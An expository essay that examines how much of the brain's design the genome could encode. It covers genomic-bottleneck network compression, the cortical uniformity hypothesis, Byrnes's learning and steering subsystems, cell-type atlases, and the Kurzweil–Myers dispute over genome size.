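The third step removes any detail that the genomic networks cannot reproduce, so over many rounds the task network's weights come to both work well and follow a compact rule. Unlike in biological evolution, what the task network learns in one round directly changes the "genome" for the next. The researchers used the method for its speed and did not intend it as a realistic model of evolution or development.

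The main test was how well the generated network performed before any further training:

| Task | Parameters in the task network | Compression | Performance before further training | Performance when fully trained without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same | 636,010 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
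| Colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as when trained | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | nearly as good as when trained | – |

A network with random weights would be about 10 percent accurate on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy also fell to 10 percent, so the genomic networks had encoded where each weight belonged, not just the right mix of large and small weights.

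These results show that large, useful networks can have short descriptions, but the compression ratios are high partly because the task networks were larger than necessary. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) report in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that a network with no middle units and only 7,840 weights gets 93 percent on the same digits. The 94 percent result used 1,973 parameters, about a quarter as many, so the saving compared with this smaller network is about fourfold rather than 322-fold.

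### Encodings based on genes

In the method that Barabási and colleagues used, each neuron has a level of expression for each of a few genes, and a separate table says how strongly each pair of genes interacts. The weights are

*W* = *XOX*ᵀ

where *X* lists the expression of each gene in each neuron, *O* is the table of interactions and *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose the sending neuron expresses only gene A, at a level of 2, and the receiving neuron expresses only gene B, at a level of 3. If the interaction between A and B is 0.5, the connection has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

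Training adjusts the expression levels and interactions instead of the weights. The encoding saves little space when it has to store every neuron's expression levels separately. Barabási and colleagues used the encoding to generate the simple digit classifier, which has 7,840 weights. With five genes, the encoding needed about half as many parameters as there are weights, and the classifier's accuracy was above 80 percent. Matching the full 93 percent required nine genes and about 90 percent as many parameters as weights.

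A second version needed far fewer parameters because it gave each gene a pattern across space. The neurons sit on a grid, and a gene's expression is highest at one point and falls off with distance. Three numbers describe this pattern, two for the position of the peak and one for its width, however many neurons the grid contains. This version reached over 80 percent accuracy with less than 2 percent as many parameters as the classifier had weights.

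The team also generated a larger network, with 784 middle units, and needed only about 150 parameters to exceed 80 percent accuracy, a roughly 4,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues needed 613 parameters to reach 79 percent with a network of about the same size. Spatial patterns of gene expression are also more biologically realistic, because morphogens form gradients across the developing cortex.

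The encoding's advantage was much smaller on photographs. The team applied it to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, but let each unit have its own weights, as neurons do. The encoded network correctly classified 52.5 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 50.6 percent for an ordinary LeNet-5 with the same number of trained parameters. On handwritten digits, an encoded version with about half as many parameters scored 96.7 percent, while the ordinary network scored 99 percent.

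### Encodings based on cell types

The cortex has far fewer neuron types than neurons, so a genome could save space by specifying connections between types rather than between individual neurons. In *Structure induces computational function in networks with diverse types of spiking neurons*, Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2021) built networks this way, using model neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do. The encoding specifies how common each type is and how likely neurons of any two types are to connect, with the probability falling as the distance between them increases. The individual connections are drawn at random from these probabilities, so the same encoding can produce many different networks.

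An evolutionary search adjusted the probabilities until the networks could do a task without learning. In one task, the network had to judge the time between two bursts of input. A description with 164 parameters produced networks with 304 neurons and 59,904 possible connections that were right 97 percent of the time. Another description, with 635 parameters, produced networks that made a simulated four-legged animal walk. The animal could still walk, though more slowly, after the team deleted 30 percent of the network's neurons at random. The method worked only with a substantial number of neuron types, which may be one reason the brain has so many.

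Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, extend the idea to connections between areas of the cortex. They imagine a cortex with 10 areas, each containing 10 cell types with 100 neurons of each type, or 10,000 neurons in total. A yes-or-no table of individual connections would need 10,000², or 100 million, bits. If the description instead gives one of four kinds of connection for every pair of cell types in every pair of areas, it needs 100² × 2 = 20,000 bits. The last step is to let all areas share four "blueprints", each of which is a table of connections between the 10 types. The blueprints take 4 × 10² × 2 = 800 bits, and choosing one for each pair of areas takes another 10² × 2 = 200, for a total of 1,000. (The paper prints larger totals, of 10¹⁰, 200,000 and 2,000 bits, but its formulas give these.)

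The final step works only to the extent that different areas of the cortex are wired the same way. Granier and colleagues argue from studies of mice and primates that they largely are, despite some specialisation.

A blueprint can also specify a way of learning. Granier and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over the connections between two cell types, scoring each candidate by how well a small network learned a simple classification task with it. The search found a circuit that carries out backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. A larger network with this circuit reached 96 percent accuracy on the same task. The researchers had fixed the properties of the neurons and synapses and the order in which signals travelled, so the search only had to find the last part of an algorithm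 they already knew. Still, the result shows that a few bits of wiring can determine whether a network learns well.

### Reusing modules

If evolution can copy a working circuit, the genome only has to specify the circuit once, plus how the copies connect. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recurrent networks, which can retain information over time because their units feed signals back to one another. The networks received binary digits one at a time. One task was to work out whether the last *n* digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and another was to compare the latest digit with earlier ones.

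A first module of 20 to 80 neurons learned the easiest version, with *n* = 2. Each time the network got more than 98 percent right, the researchers added a copy of the module to handle the next value of *n*. The connections inside the copies stayed fixed, but the links from each module to the next had to differ. The researchers either trained these links directly or had a genomic network generate each one from the positions of the two neurons it joined and the module's number.

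Two modules of 80 neurons each have 6,400 possible links between them. A chain that handles every value of *n* up to 40 has 39 modules joined by 38 sets of links, so direct training has to set 243,200 weights. The genomic network had three layers of 16 units and hardly grew as the chain got longer. The links it generated were also much more repetitive than directly trained ones. Two to six basic patterns reconstructed 90 percent of the variation in its links across the first 30 modules, compared with more than 25 for directly trained links. Some of this repetition is built in, because the same small network generates every set of links.

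In networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better. But the two methods produce weights of different sizes, and the researchers disturbed all links by the same absolute amount, which affects larger weights less. The comparison therefore does not show that compression made the networks more robust. The genomic networks were also harder to train, and some took much longer than others to start improving, depending on their random starting values.

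### Whether compression itself helps

Zador's idea that the bottleneck makes a network more general leads to a testable prediction. A compressed network should find a new task easier to learn than an uncompressed one does. The results that Shuvaev and colleagues obtained are mixed:

- Networks that started from the compressed weights for handwritten digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from random weights.
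- For photographs, compression gave the network a head start on the original task but did not make it learn any faster from there.
- When the network moved from photographs to pictures of house numbers, the compressed weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. The uncompressed weights did just as well, but the compressed version transferred 92 times fewer parameters.
- Transferring only the first layer from photographs to house numbers worked better with compression. The network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 without compression.
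- Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

The first layers of an image network tend to detect simple features that most pictures share, while the last layers are specific to the categories in the original task. Compression therefore seems to preserve whatever general structure the task has without adding any.

The most favourable result came from the simulated animal. Without compression, it often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. Networks that started from compressed weights learned only ordinary running. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered faster, apparently because they did not have to unlearn a strange way of moving. The experiment was small and used less than fivefold compression, and the researchers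 did not compare compression with other ways of discouraging strange movements.

Selecting directly for quick learning may be a better way to get it. Barabási and colleagues adjusted their wiring rules so that the resulting networks could learn to tell apart five unfamiliar written characters after seeing one example of each. A standard network trained in the same way got 89.5 percent right. The gene-based encoding got 90.5 percent with a tenth as many parameters and 83.2 percent with a thousandth as many. The encoded networks also kept their accuracy during long training, while the standard one got worse. The standard network's best accuracy was still almost as high, so most of the ability came from selecting for fast learning, not from compression.

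Evolutionary searches may benefit more from compact rules, which leave fewer numbers to adjust. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compared growth rules with direct tables of connections as ways of evolving networks for simulated animals that collect food. After 1,000 generations, the best animals with growth rules collected an average of 3,802 pieces of food, compared with 1,388 for those with direct tables. In a new environment, the advantage rose from 2.7-fold to 5.8-fold. Only eight runs used direct tables, though, and their results varied widely.

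These comparisons also don't show whether rules modelled on biology work better than other compact rules. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown by simulated development had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, but it did not compare them with networks from other indirect encodings. Barabási and colleagues made one such comparison by building weights from a mixture of fixed random patterns and training only the mixture. For their larger digit network, this did about as well as the version with spatial patterns of gene expression. Much of the compressibility in these experiments may therefore come from the task.

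### Whether real brains are wired this way

The artificial networks could develop weights that suited the encoding, but a real cortex may be harder to compress. Liu, Li and Chen (2025), in *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits*, looked for regularities in the wiring in a detailed map of a mouse's visual cortex. They divided out 3,285 small columns of 80 to 100 neurons each, and trained a model to summarise each column's wiring in 32 numbers and rebuild the wiring from those numbers. The model then generated new circuits that resembled real ones in statistics such as how many connections each neuron had and how strongly neurons formed clusters. These circuits also did better on test tasks than random networks with the same connection density.

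A complete description of a column would have to include the trained model as well as the 32 numbers. The statistics can also match even if some individual connections are wrong. The results suggest that cortical wiring is regular enough for compact rules to be useful, but the map came from a young adult mouse, so some of that regularity could come from experience. The map also provides no evidence about how genes encode the wiring.

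In a simpler circuit, approximate wiring can be enough to produce an innate behaviour. *Structural and functional properties of a probabilistic model of neuronal connectivity* describes simulations of a spinal cord network that makes an animal swim. The researchers drew the connections at random, using a probability for each pair of neurons. When they estimated these probabilities from a small number of recordings, the network produced swimming in about 60 percent of cases. When they used a more detailed anatomical model to set each neuron's position along the body and the frequency of each connection, every network produced swimming. A genome that reliably produced those positions and frequencies would not need to specify individual connections in this circuit. The same test is harder to run on the neocortex, because much of what it does depends on learning and there is no single behaviour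 like swimming to check.

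## Whether the neocortex runs one general learning algorithm

The neocortex handles vision, hearing, touch, movement, planning and language. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, every area of it runs roughly the same learning algorithm, and the areas differ mainly in what they learn from. If this is true, the genome could specify far less than it would have to if each function needed its own design.

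### Anatomy, algorithm and content

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas of the neocortex perform the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to. In the 1950s he had found that neurons in a vertical line through a cat's touch cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, which suggested that the cortex consists of many similar columns. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to neuroscience, popularised the hypothesis in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins accepts that the areas differ, as he says Mountcastle did, and sees the issue as how much they have in common.

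Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues that someone who thoroughly understood how one area of the neocortex works would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He compares the remaining differences between areas to differences in hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training a neural network, such as its size or how fast its weights change. Areas can also have different training signals and connections.

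Whether cortical areas have similar anatomy, whether they run similar algorithms, and whether they lack inborn content, such as a circuit that recognises faces before the animal has seen one, are separate questions. Similar anatomy does not guarantee a similar algorithm, since two identical computers can run different programs. Areas that share an algorithm could still have inborn content, just as two copies of a neural network can have the same code while one starts with random weights and the other with weights from earlier training. Areas could also lack inborn content without sharing an algorithm. Byrnes notes that 50,000 parts of the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and all start with nothing useful in them, although he doubts that the algorithms differ that much.

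### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiment on cortical uniformity appeared in *Nature* in April 2000. A team led by Mriganka Sur redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together in orientation columns, and the layout of these columns is the orientation map. The rewired auditory cortex also developed orientation columns and a map, which was less orderly than in a visual cortex but clearly similar. Michael Nielsen's account of the experiment in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* mistakenly describes the columns as sensors for the direction a light comes from.

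The researchers also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights that flashed from different directions. The results suggested that the animals could use the auditory cortex to see, at least in a rudimentary way. Nielsen stresses that these tests were crude. Telling one flash from another is much easier than recognising an object, so nobody knows how good the ferrets' vision was.

The experiment is strong evidence against a fixed, inborn program for sound in the auditory cortex, because orientation columns would serve no purpose in such a program. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because the visual and auditory areas both process sensory signals, and the areas behind language or planning could still work differently. In many parts of the brain, neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their connections, and this may be enough to form a map even if two areas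 have little else in common. The disorder in the map could mean that the auditory cortex differs from the visual cortex in some inborn way, or that taking an unusual route degraded the visual signals.

### Differences between areas

The anatomy of the neocortex varies between areas, so "uniformity" overstates their similarity. Most of the neocortex has six layers, but the motor cortex has hardly any layer 4, and the primary visual cortex of primates has more than six layers by some counts. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary too. Some differences, such as the border between the first two visual areas, appear before birth. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* examined nine areas of the adult cortex in six donors to find the gene regulation behind such differences.

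Byrnes replies that these are differences of degree. The hippocampus and other older parts of the cortex have as few as three layers, and the tissue changes gradually from three layers to six. He takes this gradual change as a sign of one adjustable algorithm, because no gradual series of useful programs connects an algorithm that sorts a list to one that solves logic puzzles. But he describes a change in anatomy, and the tissue in between could contain two kinds of circuit in varying proportions.

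Some evidence also suggests that the older and newer parts of the cortex work differently. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) reports that mammals with a relatively large neocortex tend to have a relatively small limbic system, a group of structures that includes the hippocampus. It treats the two as separate computational systems. The neocortex could still run a single algorithm even if the rest of the cortex does not use it.

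### Early abilities

Neurons in an animal's visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles even if its eyelids stay shut from birth. This selectivity may seem inborn, but the waves of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open could train the visual cortex without any light. Blocking these waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Training by retinal waves is a convincing explanation in this case, but this kind of explanation also makes the hypothesis of one general learning algorithm harder to refute, since a proponent can attribute almost any early ability to activity in the womb.

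Newborns' interest in faces raises a similar problem. Byrnes attributes it to the brainstem, which has its own visual system. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023 and argued that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. The macaques that grew up without seeing faces never developed patches of cortex specialised for faces, which also supports Byrnes.

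Language is harder for the uniformity view to explain. Nielsen lists verbs, pronouns and swear words among the features that all human cultures share, and much the same brain areas handle language in nearly everyone. This fits Zador's suggestion that inborn wiring in these areas gives children a head start. A proponent of uniformity can answer that these areas run the same algorithm as the rest of the neocortex but have unusual connections, for instance between regions for hearing and memory. The genome would still have to specify those connections.

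The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky rejected the search for a single principle. In *The Society of Mind* he described the mind as a large collection of simple but very different processes, and wrote that "the power of intelligence stems from our vast diversity". He later defended this view by noting that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei (compact clusters of neurons), many of which differ in structure and function. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen replies that varied structures can still follow from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both planets and comets.

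That shows only that common principles are possible. A more specific reply is that Minsky was counting parts of the whole brain, and most of its nuclei lie outside the neocortex. A fairly uniform neocortex could coexist with hundreds of specialised circuits elsewhere, which is roughly what Byrnes proposes.

### Learning from scratch

In Byrnes's terminology, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does a memory that starts out empty. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He includes the whole cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small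 region that regulates hunger, body temperature and other basic needs.

Learning from scratch still requires a lot of innate design, including a learning algorithm, an architecture and hyperparameters. A convolutional network, for example, can start with random weights, but its architecture already favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. Something a brain learns from scratch can also be innate in the ordinary sense. Byrnes imagines a bird that can judge from birth what a good song sounds like but has to discover by trial and error how to sing it. If every member of the species learns the same song, it is reasonable to call the song innate.

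Cortical uniformity is one reason Byrnes thinks that the cortex learns from scratch. Adult areas do very different things, and if they share an algorithm, the differences must come from something else, most obviously learning. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can likewise learn to produce text, images or robot movements depending on their training data. Byrnes sees no other way to make sense of uniformity, but areas could also share an algorithm and start with different inborn connection strengths. The genome might generate those strengths from compact rules, as the genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues did.

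Another of his reasons comes from granule cells, tiny and very numerous neurons found mainly in the cerebellum. Each combines a few signals, apparently chosen at random from those nearby. If each cell takes four of 100 nearby signals, there are about 3.9 million possible combinations. A genome would need about 22 bits per cell to specify the right one, while a random choice needs none. With enough cells, some combinations will be useful by chance, but everything downstream has to learn from scratch which ones those are. This argument fits the cerebellum better than the neocortex, where it is doubtful that early connections are so random.

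A more basic objection is that a brain has no clear starting state. Some neurons already fire and change their synapses while others are still migrating, so construction and learning overlap for months. In response, Byrnes asks whether a program that did what the neocortex does, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. Such a program could start from random weights even though no real brain does. This keeps the idea viable as a claim about algorithms, but makes experiments on embryos a less direct test of it.

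### The rocket engineering argument

Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, and he considers people's ability to learn rocket engineering better evidence for this than the size of the genome. Their ancestors never had to learn it, and nothing those ancestors did was much like it, unless the comparison is broad enough to include both making tools and tracking animals. Natural selection therefore cannot have built anything into the brain specifically for rocket engineering.

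An algorithm that can learn such a subject has to rely on assumptions that hold almost everywhere. Byrnes's examples are that patterns tend to recur, things often consist of other things, and patterns tend to be local in time and space. He doubts that an algorithm with only such assumptions could be impossibly complicated.

The argument works well against the idea that the neocortex is only a set of separate tools for problems our ancestors faced. It is less convincing as evidence that the neocortex's complexity is limited, because a design can be general and still very large. An operating system, for example, can run programs its developers never imagined, and it may have millions of lines of code.

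Engineers may also reuse abilities that evolved for narrower purposes. Imagining how two parts of an engine fit together may draw on an inborn feel for solid objects, and reading a textbook draws on whatever inborn ability humans have for language. Engineers also start with what earlier generations discovered, rather than working out rocket engineering alone. The argument still makes it very likely that the brain has a general learning algorithm, but it doesn't show how much specialised help that algorithm gets.

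### The steering subsystem

Much of that help could come from outside the neocortex. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and children learn to talk, even though the cortex has largely the same structure in squirrels and humans. Byrnes explains the difference by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly inborn. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

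The steering subsystem also controls behaviour that has to work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, it could not contain this detector. Some cortical neurons may learn to respond to a dark, growing shape overhead, but genes cannot specify a connection from them to the escape circuit, because which neurons respond depends on learning. This would explain why mammals have a second, mostly inborn visual system in the superior colliculus.

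Rewards that depend on learned ideas pose the same problem. People fear spiders they have only heard about, although no gene can specify which neurons will represent the word "spider". Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, explains Byrnes's solution in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. It works in four steps:

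1. An inborn detector responds to something small and dark that moves quickly towards the body, and the person flinches.
2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem receives signals from much of the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
3. Inputs that help the prediction grow stronger, including those from neurons that have come to represent spiders.
4. The word "spider" activates some of the same neurons, so it can now trigger the prediction, and with it some of the fear.

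Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors. The genome has to specify only the crude detector, the flinch and an untrained predictor. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, but the details are still largely hypothetical.

### Marblestone's argument about rewards

In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone argues that evolution put much of the brain's design into its training signals. In machine learning, these signals come from loss functions, which measure an error that training reduces, and reward functions, which score outcomes that training makes more likely. AI researchers tend to use mathematically simple functions, such as a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many specialised ones, which act on different areas and at different ages. He proposed a version of this idea in 2016, before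 he took up Byrnes's theory.

Fruit flies provide some support. They have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that often acts as a training signal, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. Young songbirds show that a reward can depend on a fairly complicated calculation. A bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. These cases show that varied training signals exist, but not how much DNA they take up.

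Marblestone explains the difference in the genetic information needed by analogy with computer code. A program for a neural network with eight layers is hardly longer than one for three layers, because it repeats the same instructions. A program for innate drives needs separate instructions for spiders, food, friends and mates. Patel suggests that this program could still be short, since a reward function might take one line of code and a brain might need a thousand such functions. At 50 characters per line, they would take up 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the 64 megabytes of DNA that Rands and colleagues estimated to be under constraint.

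That figure is probably much too low. A line that rewards an animal for avoiding spiders is short only if another part of the program can already detect them. This problem also comes up in the interview, where Marblestone replies that wiring up the inborn senses is one more reason to expect the steering subsystem to use a lot of DNA. His claim is about how the DNA is divided among functions, so it could be true even if the total is small. When Patel asks how many millions of base pairs the drives take, Marblestone gives no estimate, but he notes that much of the genome goes towards having a working cell, which humans have in common with yeast.

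### What cell types show

The main evidence for this division of the budget comes from atlases of cell types. Researchers make these atlases by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells. A program then sorts cells with similar gene activity into clusters, which the researchers treat as types.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4 million cells from the mouse brain into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neurons. They divided most of the neurons into six broad groups:

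| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the neocortex, hippocampus and related areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring region | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, apart from inhibitory neurons | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

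Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. Some clusters belong to two groups. The last three rows contain 3,875 clusters, about three quarters of all neuron types. These rows match the steering subsystem only roughly, since they include some types from the cerebellum and amygdala, but the imbalance is still large. The cortex and closely related structures take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major part of the mouse brain, yet the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most neuron types.

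*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern using a different method. Its atlas has 4,998 cell clusters, with the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, two parts of the brainstem. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* also reports lower cellular diversity in the cortex and striatum, so the ranking of regions doesn't depend on one team's methods.

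Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, interpret the pattern to mean that the learning subsystem grows by copying the same circuits, while the steering subsystem grows by adding new cell types. The number of cell types in the learning subsystem therefore rises much more slowly than its number of neurons. They describe both subsystems with power laws, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. For example, ten times as many neurons would mean only 1.6 times as many types with an exponent of 0.2, but 16 times as many with an exponent of 1.2.

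Chen and Macosko helped produce the Langlieb atlas, credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of two subsystems, and thank Marblestone for his advice, so their review does not independently confirm the theory. The cell counts do not depend on the theory, but they also fit other explanations. For example, Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain are older and mainly handle survival, and so have kept many dedicated cell types, while the upper parts handle adaptation and have changed faster.

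The counts also don't show how distinct the types are. Chen and Macosko describe the types in the brainstem and hypothalamus as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that those types are closely related, whereas the cortex has fewer types that differ more. A type that differs from a similar one in the activity of only a few genes may require very little extra DNA. A single area of the cortex also contains more types than many individual nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These regions have high totals because they contain many small nuclei with different types in each, while neighbouring areas of the cortex share many of their types.

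Researchers also don't agree on how many cell types there are. According to *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, the number of proposed types in one family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex has doubled or tripled from one study to the next as researchers sampled more cells. Comparisons between regions within one atlas are more reliable than absolute numbers, because the same method applies to every region.

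Marblestone argues that inborn wiring needs special cell types because neurons must carry different molecules to find the right partners. Gradients can also provide these molecular differences. The map from the retina to the superior colliculus, which is part of the steering subsystem, forms through gradients of a few proteins, with no separate cell type for each position. The number of cell types is therefore only an indirect measure of how much wiring the genome specifies.

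### The learning rule's share of the DNA

Even so, a difference in the number of cell types could mean a larger difference in DNA, because the number of possible connections between types grows with the square of the number of types. Suppose the learning subsystem has 500 types and the steering subsystem has 4,000. A yes-or-no table of which types connect to which would take 500² = 250,000 bits (about 31 kilobytes) for the learning subsystem and 4,000² = 16 million bits (2 megabytes) for the steering subsystem, or 64 times as much. The real difference is probably smaller, since most pairs of types never come near each other and closely related types can share rules.

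The DNA for a general learning rule could therefore be a small part of the DNA for the whole brain, but no one has measured it. The two subsystems share most of their genes, so the amount of DNA attributed to the neocortex is close to the whole brain's total if shared genes count, and could be tiny if they do not.

A designer who wanted only the brain's general intelligence could leave out much of the steering subsystem, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. Byrnes thinks social instincts are unnecessary too, since people with very different social instincts can all be highly intelligent. But he suspects a learner needs some inborn drives at the start, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to speech. Marblestone gives the drives a larger role, because he thinks they may explain how people learn so much from so little experience. If he is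 right, a description of the learning rule alone would omit much of what makes human learning efficient.

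## Whether genome size limits the complexity of the brain's design

Nobody knows how much of the DNA that shapes the brain specifies a learning rule and how much specifies inborn drives, but the size of the genome may still limit their combined complexity. Ray Kurzweil has argued that it does, and that the limit is low enough to make the brain's design manageable. A 2010 dispute over his argument was partly about what "complexity" means and partly about how much information an embryo gets from sources other than DNA.

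### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil made the argument in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, quotes a press report of the talk in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started from 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which he put at about 800 million bytes. He then reasoned as follows:

800 million bytes, after lossless compression = 50 million bytes

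50 million bytes ÷ 2 (the brain's share) = 25 million bytes

25 million bytes ÷ 25 bytes per line = 1 million lines of code

The press report leaves out the 25 bytes per line, but the last two totals imply it.

Kurzweil had earlier given a lower figure in *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, where he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. He estimated that listing the brain's connections would take a million times as much data as the genome. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves, partly in response to experience.

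The smallest published compressed file of the human genome takes 539 megabytes, so neither 23 nor 50 megabytes is a realistic compressed size. Fifty megabytes happens to be close to the amount of functional DNA. Assigning half of that to the brain is a guess, because the brain's share could be between 7 and 63 megabytes, depending on how the genes it shares with other organs are counted. A fair comparison with computer code would compress the code too. If a typical line has 40 characters and compresses to a quarter of its size, it takes ten bytes, so 25 megabytes would hold 2.5 million lines.

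These corrections hardly affect Kurzweil's main point that a system comparable to the brain would not need trillions of lines of code. At ten bytes per line, even the whole uncompressed genome corresponds to only about 78 million lines.

### The 2010 dispute

Myers objected to the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote, and the program is the organism's development. On this view, DNA supplies molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain then takes shape through interactions among billions of cells. Biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions.

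One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. He calculated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. That figure is too low, because it applies the average compression of the whole genome to protein-coding DNA, which hardly compresses. At two bits each, the 552 letters that code for RHEB take 138 bytes. But Myers was right that the function of a short gene can be hard to work out. Nobody could deduce what RHEB does from its sequence, and biologists had to find out by experiment that it activates one protein complex and inhibits another.

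Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from DNA. He had used the genome's size as one of several arguments that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists believe. He also corrected the press report's timescale, saying he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades rather than one. He cited repetition as further evidence of simplicity, describing the cerebellum as a module of four types of neurons repeated about ten billion times, and the cortex as a more complicated module repeated about a billion times.

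In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that a "seed of information" sets no upper limit on a process if later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and uses the count to claim that creating every operating system and computer game takes little information, even though a perfect copy of the chip would not include the games.

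The comparison counts against the claim that the genome limits the complexity of an adult mind, because the games contain information that programmers added later, much as an adult's brain contains information from experience. It does not count against a limit on innate design, which corresponds to the chip. Myers's general statement is also true only if the added information comes from outside. A process that follows fixed rules without outside input can produce something very intricate, but the starting point and the rules together still completely describe the result.

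The neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), although he found Myers too harsh. Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella objected that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, depth perception needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that anyone could describe the cortex as one module repeated a billion times, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

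Kurzweil's wording was poor, but the brain's innate design can be defined to include rules for responding to input such as light or speech, which avoids the problem. The length of those rules does not depend on what a particular child sees or hears, just as the length of a program that adds two numbers does not depend on the numbers. Measuring it therefore does not require identifying a state of the brain before it receives any input.

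Novella's point about modules is correct for exact copies, but copies can differ without much extra DNA. The gradients that guide axons from the retina give each axon a different target, and experience can account for further differences. Novella accepted that the simple grid of the primary visual cortex might fit Kurzweil's description, but he thought the areas behind abstract thought and planning could be much more complicated. Nobody could rule that out in 2010, and the evidence for cortical uniformity is still weakest for those areas.

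### The exact bound

The size of the genome does set a limit, as long as the calculation includes everything else that development uses. If *K*(*x*) is the description length of *x* on some ordinary computer, then:

*K*(innate design) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(other inherited inputs) + *K*(reading machinery) + *c*

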